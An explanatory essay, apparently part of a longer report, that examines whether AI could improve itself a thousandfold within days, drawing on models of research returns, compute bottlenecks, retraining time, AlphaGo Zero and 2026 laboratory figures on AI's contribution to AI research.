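That would help, but less than it seems to. People or earlier AIs designed the spring run, so it would bring one large gain without any contribution from the day-0 AI. The developers would also have been using the fast loops for months before day 0, with AI that was nearly as good, so they would probably have already made the easiest improvements. The story is most plausible if reaching human level opens up many quick improvements that slightly weaker AI had missed. Nobody can rule this out, but it is another assumption.

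Ord suggests that governments might require AI companies to report their generation times, particularly for pretraining and reinforcement learning. If either began to fall quickly, that would give much earlier warning than a jump in ability.

### Shorter training runs

Months-long training is the most obvious obstacle to a fast software intelligence explosion, but Eth and Davidson think it would probably delay the explosion rather than prevent it. A company can use more efficient training to shorten the next run, build a more powerful model, or both. Suppose training takes two months and better algorithms make it 30 times as efficient. The company could finish the next run in a third of the time, about 20 days, and still give the new model ten times as much effective training.

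If each run takes a fixed fraction *k* of the time of the one before, the total time for all future runs is

first run / (1 − *k*)

When the first run takes two months and *k* is 0.9, the company could complete any number of runs within 20 months. With a *k* of 0.75, it would need only eight months. This is the halving series again, but the terms shrink more slowly. Efficiency gains that go into saving time can't also go into making the AI better, so progress speeds up less than it would without retraining. Eth and Davidson accept that a company may have enough efficiency gains to keep returns above the tipping point or to keep shortening its runs, but not both.

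The first run is the problem for the reference story, because the total time cannot be shorter than that run, even if all later runs take no time. For all the runs to fit into five days, the first could take at most 30 hours if *k* is 0.75, or 12 hours if *k* is 0.9.

A company could choose to train a model for only 24 hours. Eth and Davidson point out that the length of training is a trade-off, and that when progress is very fast, a model that takes two months to train will be out of date before it is ready. But on the same chips, a one-day run does a sixtieth of the computation of a two-month run, so the training method used for the one-day run would have to be 60 times as efficient to match the older model. At the fourfold yearly gain that Eth and Davidson estimate for current software, that is about three years of progress.

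They also list ways to avoid retraining. AI researchers might modify parts of an existing model, rely on scaffolds and brief fine-tuning, or abandon today's methods for AI that needs little or no training. Any of these could make the rounds much shorter. The last would best support the story, but the AI would have to invent the new kind of AI, get it working and make it better than the old kind within days.

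Tom Davidson used a spreadsheet model to estimate how much retraining would slow a software intelligence explosion in *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). In the model, the explosion takes about three times as long as it would without retraining if the first training run lasts 100 days, and about twice as long if it lasts 30 days. In all but very extreme cases, the explosion lasts more than ten months with the 100-day run and more than seven months with the 30-day run. Forethought, the research organisation that published the note, calls it rough and says it is less confident than usual in the methods and conclusions.

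Even Davidson's faster case lasts over 40 times as long as the reference story. Yet Eth and Davidson also think that if a software intelligence explosion occurs, AI software might soon be doubling every few days or faster. These views are compatible because the first few rounds take up most of the time, as in the halving series, which takes four years even though its last rounds are very short.

### Floors and ceilings

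Ord thinks every loop probably contains some step that needs a minimum amount of time, so rounds can't keep getting shorter forever, even if AI can make the loop much faster than it is today. Once rounds reach their minimum length, growth depends on the gain per round. Ability grows linearly if each round adds the same amount, and exponentially if each round multiplies it by the same factor. If the minimum is one day and every round doubles ability, a thousandfold gain takes ten days.

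Ability may also have a ceiling, and Ord distinguishes several:

- *Intelligence itself.* Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world. It could lose a game that began from a bad enough position, and it could not predict every chaotic system.
- *Resources.* The solar system has one star out of some 200 billion in the galaxy. If a mind that used them all would be smarter, that level is a very long way off.
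- *The type of hardware.* The best possible silicon chip may be far below what physics allows.
- *The type of algorithm.* The best possible neural network may use computing power much less well than some other design could.
- *Training data.* Existing data lacks much of what people know but can't easily put into words, and the AI may be unable to collect it quickly.
- *The starting point.* Limitations of the first AI may stop the climb before any of the other ceilings matter.

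Ord lists reasons why an intelligence explosion might end far below the perfectly rational or all-knowing mind that writers sometimes assume it must produce, and why two explosions might end at different levels. A ceiling can also slow progress well before the AI reaches it. In the standard equation for growth that levels off, dA/dt = *k*A − *k*A²/K, where K is the ceiling, the proportional growth rate falls to about half its original value by the time ability is halfway to the ceiling. If the ceiling were a thousand times the starting level, an AI that followed this equation would slow noticeably and never quite complete the reference story.

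Ord combines the floor and the ceiling in a sequence he finds plausible. At first, people do all the research, and AI ability grows exponentially at a human pace. As AI takes over more of the work, rounds get shorter and the growth rate climbs. When rounds reach their floor, growth becomes exponential again, at a much faster rate than at first. Later, ability levels off as it approaches the ceiling.

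The reference story looks most like the period after rounds have reached their minimum length, because its doubling time hardly changes. But in Ord's sequence, that period follows a long climb, which begins while people still do much of the research. The story has no climb after day 0, so the climb would have to happen before then. The minimum length would also have to be very short. If one round took even a week, each round would have to make the AI about 16,000 times better to keep it doubling every 12 hours.

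## Estimates of the returns to AI research and of the need for computing power

The reference story requires a returns parameter, *r*, of about 1.09, as well as short rounds. Economists have estimated *r* from the record of human researchers in several fields.

### Dividing output by input

The simplest way to estimate *r* is to divide the growth rate of a field's software efficiency by the growth rate of the research that went into it. If efficiency doubles every year and the number of researchers doubles every two years, *r* is 2. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho call this the naive method in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024). It works only once both quantities are growing steadily. In a young field, efficiency may be growing fast because the easy ideas haven't been found yet, and the method then overestimates the returns.

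Stockfish, a free chess program, shows how large the error can be. Erdil and colleagues treated a gain of about 99 Elo points as a doubling of efficiency, and measured research input by the number of tests that developers ran each day on the project's shared testing platform. Efficiency grew by 55 percent a year and testing by 23 percent, so the naive method gives an *r* of 2.4, which implies an explosion. When they fitted the full growth equation to 255 measurements, they got an *r* of 0.83 (standard error 0.15), which implies a fizzle.

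The estimates for four other fields relied on only an average rate of progress. Two of these fields, computer vision and reinforcement learning, belong to AI. The others were linear programming, which is the mathematics of allocating resources within limits, and SAT solvers, which look for a way to make a logical formula true. Research input was the number of people who had published on the subject. The estimates started with a very wide range of possible values for *r*, from about 0.03 to 37, and the average rate of progress narrowed that range.

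Eth and Davidson's study also compares software progress with growth in the number of researchers. The rates of progress they collected vary widely. The efficiency of training AI doubled every 25 days for the video game Dota and every four to six months for translation. Among algorithms in general, nearly half the types barely improved over several decades. Eth and Davidson gave most weight to language models, whose training efficiency doubled about every eight months. They concluded that software is probably improving faster than the research effort behind it is growing, which would put *r* above 1. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, lists their range for *r* as 1 to 4.

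Ho and Whitfill applied the method of Erdil and colleagues to language models in a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*. They used published papers as the research input.

| Field | Research input | Central *r* | Range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (Stockfish) | Tests per day | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Linear programming | Authors | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 | Erdil and colleagues |
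| Computer vision | Authors | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Reinforcement learning | Authors | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 | Erdil and colleagues |
| SAT solvers | Authors | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Language models | Papers | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Several fields | Researchers | None | 1–4 | Eth and Davidson |

(The chess range is a 95 percent interval that Tadepalli worked out from the standard error. The ranges based on authors and papers are 90 percent intervals.)

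A field can have a high *r* despite slow progress if its number of researchers also grows slowly. SAT solvers took two years to double in efficiency, while computer vision took nine months. But the figures imply that the number of authors grew by only about 9 percent a year for SAT solvers, compared with about 90 percent for computer vision. The two-year estimate for SAT solvers is weakly supported. Erdil and colleagues combined the two-year doubling of Moore's law with a remark in another paper's abstract that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware.

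Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges include 1. A value slightly below 1 would add little time to the reference story. With Stockfish's λ and β (0.39 and 0.48), each doubling would take only 6 percent longer than the one before. If the first doubling took 15 hours, the thousandfold gain would arrive after about eight days instead of five.

The story would fail if *r* were much lower, as it is in the best-known historical estimate. Bloom and colleagues, whose figures on Moore's law Thorstad used against Bostrom, also studied the productivity of the whole US economy. They estimated the amount of research effort each year by dividing research spending by researchers' wages. Between 1948 and 2014, this effort grew by about 5.2 percent a year, while productivity grew by only 1.4 percent. Their central estimate of *r* is 0.32. If AI research had such low returns, a thousandfold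 gain that began with a 15-hour doubling would take about 1,200 years.

The economy is a poor stand-in for AI software because AI software has progressed much faster. It mainly shows that returns can stay far below 1 for a long time, though even this depends on whether the research figures are the right ones to use. Erdil and colleagues refitted the data and got an *r* of about 0.25, close to the original. But they found that the data are also consistent with a λ of zero, which would mean that extra research effort had no effect on productivity.

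### Researchers and chips grew together

In the US data, research effort and productivity both rose smoothly for decades, with a correlation of 0.97. This makes it hard to separate the effect of more researchers from the effect of ideas becoming harder to find, which requires years in which effort and productivity moved differently. Erdil and colleagues estimate that 67 years of data are equivalent to only about three independent observations for this purpose.

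At AI laboratories, a third quantity, computing power, rose at the same time. Ho and Whitfill looked at OpenAI from the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Its staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and its spending on computing power about 3.7-fold, while the training efficiency of language models rose about threefold a year. If staff are the only research input, these rates give an *r* of about 1.3. Ho and Whitfill instead gave computing power two-thirds of the weight, because they guess that it accounts for about two-thirds of research spending. That gives an *r* of about 0.96. Whether the estimate falls above or below the tipping point therefore depends on how much of the progress is credited to computing power.

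No laboratory has tried hiring researchers by the million without buying any chips, which is roughly what a software intelligence explosion would amount to.

Ho and Whitfill describe other problems with the data. Language models use ideas from outside the field, such as the "residual connections" developed by computer vision researchers, and OpenAI's work often draws on academic research. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than the laboratories, so counting it would lower the growth of the input and raise *r*. For output, they have only an average growth rate for software, and they had to assume that progress was steady. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, may have sped up progress.

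In all four fields where Erdil and colleagues used a single average rate, the median value of λ is above 1, so doubling the number of researchers would more than double the pace of progress. That is hard to believe, since researchers duplicate one another's work, and it gives some reason to doubt the estimates. Ho and Whitfill hope that the ratio of λ to β is still about right even if the individual estimates are not.

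They also worry about the growth equation itself. Economists wrote it for a world in which the number of researchers grows by a few percent a year, and it has no hard limit on how much research can happen at once. With infinitely many researchers, it predicts infinite progress in five minutes. A cascade story pushes the equation towards this extreme, because it assumes an enormous research workforce and only a few days. The economist Philip Trammell has proposed a version in which the current quality of the software limits how much extra researchers can add at any moment. His version gives more sensible results but is harder to estimate from data.

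### A thousand times the labour

An automated researcher still needs chips to test its ideas. The same hardware also has to run the researcher and train new models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers these three uses of computing power separately and treats a shortage for any of them as a possible bottleneck. Human labour is another possible bottleneck for as long as AI can do only parts of the research.

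The effect of a shortage of computing power depends on how easily labour can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ (sigma). Suppose wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of computing power. If σ is 2, a company that wants to do the same research as cheaply as possible raises its ratio of computing power to labour by 2 percent. If σ is zero, it keeps the ratio as it was, because each researcher needs a fixed number of experiments. Labour and computing power are called substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

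Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combine labour L and computing power for experiments K into one amount of research input, F:

F = (γ·K^s + (1 − γ)·L^s)^(1/s), where s = (σ − 1)/σ

Here γ (gamma) is the weight of computing power. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes F = K^γ · L^(1−γ).

The table applies this to the reference story, with γ set to two-thirds, in line with Ho and Whitfill's guess, and K, L and F all starting at 1. Labour then rises 1,000-fold while the number of chips stays the same. The last column shows how much labour it would take to make research go 360 times as fast as at first, the speed-up the reference story needs over a world where software improves threefold a year.

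| σ | Research input with 1,000 times the labour | Labour needed for a 360-fold speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 174 times | 2,100 times |
| 1 | 10 times | 47 million times |
| 0.5 | 1.5 times | No amount is enough |
| 0 | No change | No amount is enough |

These figures are generous, since they assume no duplicated work. With a σ of 0.5, even infinitely many researchers could raise research input by at most half, because they would all be waiting for experiments.

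Substitution also determines whether progress can keep speeding up. Whitfill and Wu show that if σ is above 1, an *r* above 1 is still enough. If σ is exactly 1, *r* multiplied by labour's share of the research input has to be above 1. With a one-third share, Ho and Whitfill's estimate for language models falls from 1.89 to 0.63, and they note that all their estimates drop below 1. If σ is below 1, progress can speed up indefinitely only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, because a constant number of human researchers could then set off an explosion without any help from AI.

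### Two answers from the same laboratories

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek behaved between 2014 and 2024. Over that period computing power became much cheaper compared with researchers' time. If the two are good substitutes, the companies should have shifted strongly towards computing power.

The estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between research labor and computing power, is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. On this evidence, researchers could make up for a lack of chips, so a software intelligence explosion is at least possible.

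But a researcher may need an experiment of a certain size rather than a certain amount of computing power. If an idea has to be tested in a model nearly as large as the best ones, each experiment needs more computing power as the best models grow. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the analysis using the number of near-frontier experiments that each company had enough computing power to run. They estimated σ at −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, additional labour would be useless without more experiments.

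Both estimates start from the fact that the companies spent a growing share of their research money on computing power. The price per calculation had fallen, so by that measure the companies seem to have bought more computing power because it was cheaper. But the price per frontier experiment had risen faster than wages, which makes the companies seem to have kept paying more because they couldn't do without it.

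The data can't show which reading is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Nobody outside the companies knows how much computing power went into research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of what went into training, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. They acknowledge that this could badly distort the frontier-experiments estimate, because it implies that the number of such experiments never changed.

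They checked their results in several ways and describe the outcomes as qualitatively similar. The low estimate stayed near or below zero, but the high one varied more. It fell to 1.49 when they used only the years from 2020, and to 0.89, slightly below the threshold of 1 for an explosion, when they calculated the price of computing power differently.

OpenAI, at least, acquired computing power faster than it hired staff, so each employee had more to work with every year. In a cascade, automated researchers sharing a fixed stock of chips would each have far less. OpenAI's progress therefore doesn't show that research could advance well with so little computing power per researcher.

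### Smaller experiments and better ones

One reply to the objection is that AI researchers wouldn't waste experiments as people do. They could think for longer about each idea, discard the bad ones and design each test to answer several questions at once. Whitfill and Wu mention this as a reason why labour might replace computing power. This is surely true to some extent, but better choices can save only the experiments that would otherwise have been wasted. If researchers learn nothing from four in five experiments, then with perfect choices the same chips could run at most five times as many useful ones.

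Smaller experiments could save more computing power. If a test that uses a thousandth of the computing power reliably predicts the full-size result, a company can run a thousand tests in place of one. In Whitfill and Wu's model, however, this saving doesn't change the conditions for an intelligence explosion if it stays the same size. Each researcher can run more experiments at the start, but the total still doesn't grow as the number of researchers does. To remove the bottleneck, AI would have to keep getting better at predicting full-size results from small tests.

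Eth and Davidson also expect better algorithms to reduce the computing power that experiments need. That would help with training a model to a fixed level of ability, such as one as good as last year's, but not with near-frontier experiments, because the same algorithms also improve the best models and the experiments have to keep up with them. So the disagreement is over whether researchers can keep finding improvements to the best models by working with much smaller ones.

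Some evidence suggests that it is hard to judge from a small test how much a change will help at large scale. Tadepalli cites a study in which researchers retrained older kinds of AI model with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, of which a factor of about 2,700 came from changes whose benefit depends on scale. A small test could easily have made such a change look unimportant. Small tests can still be useful, because researchers can run them at several small sizes and look at the trend.

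Ho and Whitfill think that more statistical analysis of old data will add little, so they propose experiments. A laboratory could randomly give some researchers large computing budgets and others small ones, then compare how much they discover. It could also take algorithms that look promising in small training runs and check how many still work in large ones. Finally, it could test how much of the past progress credited to software came from better training data. If most of that progress came from data, Ho and Whitfill would think an intelligence explosion less likely, although they point out that AI might also help to produce better data.

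They don't expect such experiments to resolve everything. Testing an algorithm at the frontier takes as much computing power as a frontier model, which only a few companies have. Randomised budgets would also compare human researchers who have somewhat more chips with those who have somewhat fewer, a difference far smaller than a thousandfold change. Even so, the experiments would break the link between labour and computing power that makes the historical data unreliable.

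### Novices and leading researchers

So far, a better AI has counted only as more research labour. Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, points out that if labour is just a quantity, then, absurdly, enough first-year computer science students could together do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. By the same reasoning, enough copies of a weak AI could replace a strong one. But adding more students doesn't help if none of them knows how to do a necessary part of the work.

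Tadepalli's model therefore divides AI research into many tasks and lets AI progress in two ways. *Capability* is the share of the tasks that AI can do. *Efficiency* is how much work it does on those tasks per unit of computing power. The tasks are complements, so excellent code can't make up for a lack of good research questions.

If only efficiency improves, AI labour becomes abundant on some tasks while people hold up the rest. Research output can then never exceed

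L / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

where L is now human labour alone, α (alpha) is the share of tasks that AI can do, and σ measures how well one task can replace another. With Tadepalli's central value for σ, 0.61, unlimited AI labour on half of the tasks would multiply research output by at most six. On 90 percent of the tasks, the limit would be about 370.

If only capability improves, AI can do more and more of the tasks, but the same chips have to cover all of them. The company has a more versatile workforce that isn't any larger. So an explosion needs both kinds of progress, and each has to be fast enough compared with the growth of research effort:

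- *Efficiency condition:* the growth rate of efficiency, divided by the growth rate of research input, is above 1.
- *Capability condition:* the rate at which the human-only share of tasks shrinks, divided by (1 − σ) times the growth rate of research input, is above 1.

The efficiency ratio is the same as *r*, except that Tadepalli uses the cost of running AI instead of the cost of training it. The central estimate is that efficiency rises about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold, for a ratio of 1.07.

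Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a full list of the tasks in AI research. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, which doubled about every 131 days from 2023, and attributes 46 percent of its growth to software. To estimate how much research work consists of long tasks, Tadepalli uses METR's set of tasks and calculates that every doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the work that only people could do before. The resulting capability ratio is 3.45. This is a long chain of inference, and the 60 percent depends on the lengths of just 15 tasks that took people more than four hours.

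To account for the uncertainty, Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of plausible values. Both conditions held in 49 percent of the draws, only the capability condition held in 37 percent, and only the efficiency condition held in 7 percent. Tadepalli warns against reading 49 percent as the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges Tadepalli chose to cover the published evidence. A more robust result is that the efficiency ratio was the lower of the two in 80 percent of the draws, which makes efficiency the more likely obstacle.

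Efficiency is also the value researchers know least about. The four estimates that Tadepalli combined range from a gain of about 9 percent a year to more than threefold. Used alone, they would put the efficiency ratio anywhere between about 0.1 and 1.4. The lowest estimate counts only improvements that work equally well at every scale. Tadepalli calculates that learning the true rate would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about an explosion, more than learning all the other values together.

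The reference story is a special case because its AI matches a person at everything on day 0 and can presumably do every research task. The capability condition would then no longer matter, and the story would depend on the condition that comes closer to failing. Tadepalli's model isn't built for full automation, so its results are only suggestive here. The model also leaves out computing power for experiments, which makes an explosion look easier than it may be. It treats better research judgement than any human's as merely greater efficiency, which could make an explosion look harder than it is.

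### Help from the rest of the economy

A low *r* in software research might matter less if AI also speeds up research elsewhere. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model a network of research sectors that make one another more productive. For example, better software helps chip designers, and better chips help software researchers. The model also includes a financial loop, in which higher economic output pays for more research.

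Growth becomes explosive in the model if the technological and financial loops are together strong enough to overcome the growing difficulty of finding ideas. No single sector has to meet this condition alone. A simple simulation, based on recent AI trends, uses the assumption that AI does all software research but only 5 percent of the research in other sectors. It reaches singular growth within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent this as long as AI takes over further tasks fast enough.

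This is a serious answer to anyone who rejects an intelligence explosion because software returns might be slightly below 1 or chips might run short. But it doesn't support the reference story, which takes five days, because six years is more than 400 times as long.

### Better at what?

An AI could meet all of these conditions and still improve only at certain things. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that AI gets good at what it can practise, and that in a data centre it can mainly practise work such as programming, where the task is made of text and a computer can often check the result. For most other work, the available text describes the task without recording how anyone did it, so training on it is like teaching an AI chess from commentary instead of from games.

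Reed thinks more efficient learning wouldn't solve this, because efficiency doesn't help when the relevant data don't exist. He is also sceptical of simulations, because researchers can't tell whether a simulation of an unfamiliar job is accurate without access to the real job. Even programming tests can mislead. He notes that people who maintain software projects would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a well-known programming test. The success of a product or an election campaign also depends on how millions of people react, which nobody can know in advance. Reed concludes that AI companies will have to put their systems to work throughout the economy, slowly and at great expense, before they get superintelligence in most fields.

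Reed admits that his claim about the missing data is partly a guess, and he may underestimate how far skills carry over. A person who has learned mathematics and programming picks up many other jobs faster, but still needs practice. His argument also does not rule out the feedback loop. If "a thousand times" refers to software efficiency, the AI could still reach that figure without learning to run a company. His argument does challenge the usual next step in a cascade story, where an AI that was improving its own code is outwitting governments and curing diseases a few days later.

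Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, doubts that even AI research is easy enough to check. In his 2026 essay *Lossy self-improvement*, he accepts that AI is already helping to build better AI, but argues that each round loses something. AI agents are good at lowering a single number, such as a model's error on a test. The best researchers instead make many ideas work together, and people don't always find a model with a lower error more useful. Lambert recalls great excitement during his doctorate about "AutoML", software that automatically searched for better model designs, but says it never changed his job.

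He also expects little from running thousands of agents at once. Copies of similar models tend to propose similar ideas, and someone has to give them all useful work. He thinks many researchers could direct three or four agents, but few could come up with 300 tasks a day. Company leaders will still decide which projects get billions of dollars' worth of chips.

The growth model already includes some of these losses. For example, λ is below 1 because copies repeat one another's ideas. The shortage of human supervisors applies to today's agents but not obviously to the AI of the reference story, which could supervise itself as well as a person could. None of the models accounts for Lambert's point about measuring the wrong thing, which allows for "improvements" that turn out not to be improvements.

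The effect of these losses depends on whether they take a growing share of each gain. Suppose ten rounds of improvement would each double the AI's ability, but a fifth of every gain is lost. The AI still becomes about 360 times as capable, instead of about 1,000 times, and its growth remains exponential. Lambert expects progress to be closer to linear, which requires the share lost to rise from round to round. He says that more agents and more computing power bring more waste, but he gives no figures for how quickly it builds up.

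Lambert made a related argument in an earlier Interconnects essay, *State of play of AI progress*, in April 2025. He thought recent progress had followed the growth in computing power too closely for AI research to become a self-reinforcing loop. He suggested watching how companies divide their chips between research and serving customers. If a little more computing power for research brought extremely rapid progress, companies would make serving customers a much lower priority. He expected the share for research to fall instead. The test is imperfect, since a company that believes in an intelligence explosion may still need revenue from customers to pay for the chips.

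## What AI has so far added to AI research

At least one AI has gone from knowing nothing to superhuman ability within days, though only at a board game. AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, learned Go by playing against itself, starting with random moves and without human games to learn from. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver et al., 2017) reports that after 36 hours it was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. After three days it beat AlphaGo Lee in 100 games out of 100.

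The program combined a neural network with a search. The network suggested promising moves and estimated who would win. The search looked ahead through 1,600 simulated continuations and usually found a better move than the network's first suggestion. Training adjusted the network to predict the search's choices and the eventual winner. As the network improved, so did the search, which gave the network better moves to learn from.

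DeepMind also trained a larger network for 40 days. On the Elo scale, it compares with the earlier versions like this:

| Program | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master, which won 60 online games against professionals | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, larger network, after 40 days | 5,185 |

The larger network passed AlphaGo Lee within days but needed about 21 days to match AlphaGo Master. It gained only about 330 points in the remaining 19 days. In odds of winning, a thousandfold gain over AlphaGo Lee is 1,200 points, which would be a rating of 4,939. Even under these conditions, the network took more than two weeks to make that gain from the champion's level.

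The program's improvement levelled off partly because people had fixed the size of its network, the amount of search and the learning rule, and it could not change any of them. It got better at playing Go but not at designing Go programs. The larger network, which was trained for longer, ended up stronger than the smaller one, so the smaller one had probably not reached perfect play, which is the limit in Go as in chess.

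General research lacks most of what made this speed possible. The rules of Go are fixed, and a computer can simulate them perfectly and score a finished game instantly and without error. The program can also generate as many games as it has time for, always against an opponent of its own strength. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* gives the example of AlphaZero, a successor that mastered chess in four hours. To generate the practice games in that time, DeepMind used about 5,000 specialised chips. A single chip would have needed more than two years.

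An AI has to train a language model to find out whether a new training method works. Mathematics and programming are closer to Go. According to Transformer, an AI can create a large supply of maths problems, keep those with verified answers, and use them to train its successor. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, argues that AI research is a lot like mathematics and that AI will soon improve at it just as suddenly. Persistence and wide knowledge help in both, but a computer can check a formal proof in minutes and has no similarly quick way to check an idea about training.

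### What the laboratories report

In 2026, AI companies began to publish detailed figures on their own use of AI. Nearly all of these figures are self-reported, and outsiders cannot check most of them.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the lines of code that the company merged into production in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity rather than quality.

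Anthropic runs a more controlled test on every new model. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make that code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

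Anthropic warns that the 52 depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that real training runs would not gain as much. The number therefore doesn't measure how much AI speeds up AI development. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* explains why such gains can run out. If a program already uses a chip at 50 percent of its capacity, perfect code can only double its speed. AI that is good at this kind of work may therefore cause a "growth spurt" that ends once the remaining problems are ones AI is worse at.

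Claude has also done a research project on its own, though people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents, AI systems that work through a task by themselves, the open AI safety problem of how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Scores ran from zero, the weak supervisor's own performance, to 100 percent, the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23 percent in about a week. The agents reached 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000, but the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

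Agents did worse on questions without such a score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two cases can't establish a failure rate, and newer models may do better. Still, the contrast with Anthropic's project suggests that agents can already do the technical work of a study but have trouble recognising whether the results are worth anything.

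Anthropic tested this kind of judgement more directly. It collected 129 moments at which its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked what it would do next. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared the suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred the suggestion 51 percent of the time for the best model in November 2025, and by April 2026 this had risen to 64 percent. This sample favours the AI, because the researchers had chosen badly every time. At another 127 moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20 percent of the time.

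In September Anthropic published a broader measure, the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads". That share rose from under 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who was leading.

OpenAI announced in the same month that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern". *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Before June, OpenAI's agents worked less than the people in its research organisation, but by mid-August they were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour there.

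The agents still needed a lot of help. Between January and July, people intervened at least once in more than half of the *successful* tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning. OpenAI's staff ran more experiments per person than ever before, but they also had far more computing power than in 2025, so the agents don't account for all of the increase.

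### Why a large share can mean a small speed-up

Thorstad's point about bottlenecks also applies to these figures. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI learns to do 80 days' worth of the work instantly. If the rest goes no faster than before, the project still takes 20 days, so it is only five times as fast. If the AI instead needs a tenth of the old time for its part, the project takes 28 days and the speed-up falls to about 3.6 times.

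An AI that writes 80 percent of a project's code does less than 80 percent of the work, because coding is only part of the project. If writing code used to take 30 days of a 100-day project and AI now does four-fifths of it instantly, the project still takes 76 days, which makes it about 1.3 times as fast.

The same arithmetic applies to the 26 percent of research that Claude led. Even if that work had taken no time, research overall would have gone only about 1.35 times as fast. This assumes that the 26 percent is a share of working time, which may not be what Anthropic measured. AI can speed up research by more than that, because it also helps with work that people lead. The share of work that AI leads is therefore a poor guide to the pace of research, since it can suggest a speedup that is too large or too small.

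Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Anthropic has already run into it. As Claude wrote more code, human review became a bottleneck. The company now has an automated reviewer, which it says would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. OpenAI likewise expects its researchers to spend more of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and computing power may hold them back more as other obstacles disappear.

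Anthropic reasonably answers that if choosing a direction takes only a few percent of a researcher's time and AI does everything else, each researcher can direct many more projects. If it takes 5 percent, the limit is 20 times as many. That would transform AI research, but in the reference story, software progress has to start about 360 times faster than a threefold yearly gain. At that speed, the 100-day project takes less than seven hours, including all the choices, reviews and experiments.

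### Whether progress has sped up

Any acceleration in AI research should show up in how fast models improve. Epoch AI finds that the best models on its public index of AI test results have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. Non-reasoning models gained only six points a year, so reasoning models brought a faster pace, but the best public models have improved at a steady rate since then.

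Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* concluded in May 2026 that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough for a large acceleration. In August, Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* reported that Anthropic thought AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety document released with the model in September, Anthropic still found no sustained doubling of its pace due to AI.

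METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its researchers, and METR published the results on 5 November. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8), which amounts to about two years' progress at the earlier pace in one year.

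Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR estimated progress was about twice as fast as it had been from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration. If that means 80 percent of the extra speed, AI alone had made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

The figures below show how much depends on what one measures:

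| Estimate for Anthropic | What it measures | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Staff poll, March 2026 | Each person's output | 4 times |
| Staff polls, October 2026 | Each person's output | About 12 times |
| Opus 5.5 system card | Progress of the models | At least 1.5 times |
| Haiku 5.5 system card | Progress of the models | 1.7 times |
| METR, November 2026 | Progress of the models | 1.9 times |

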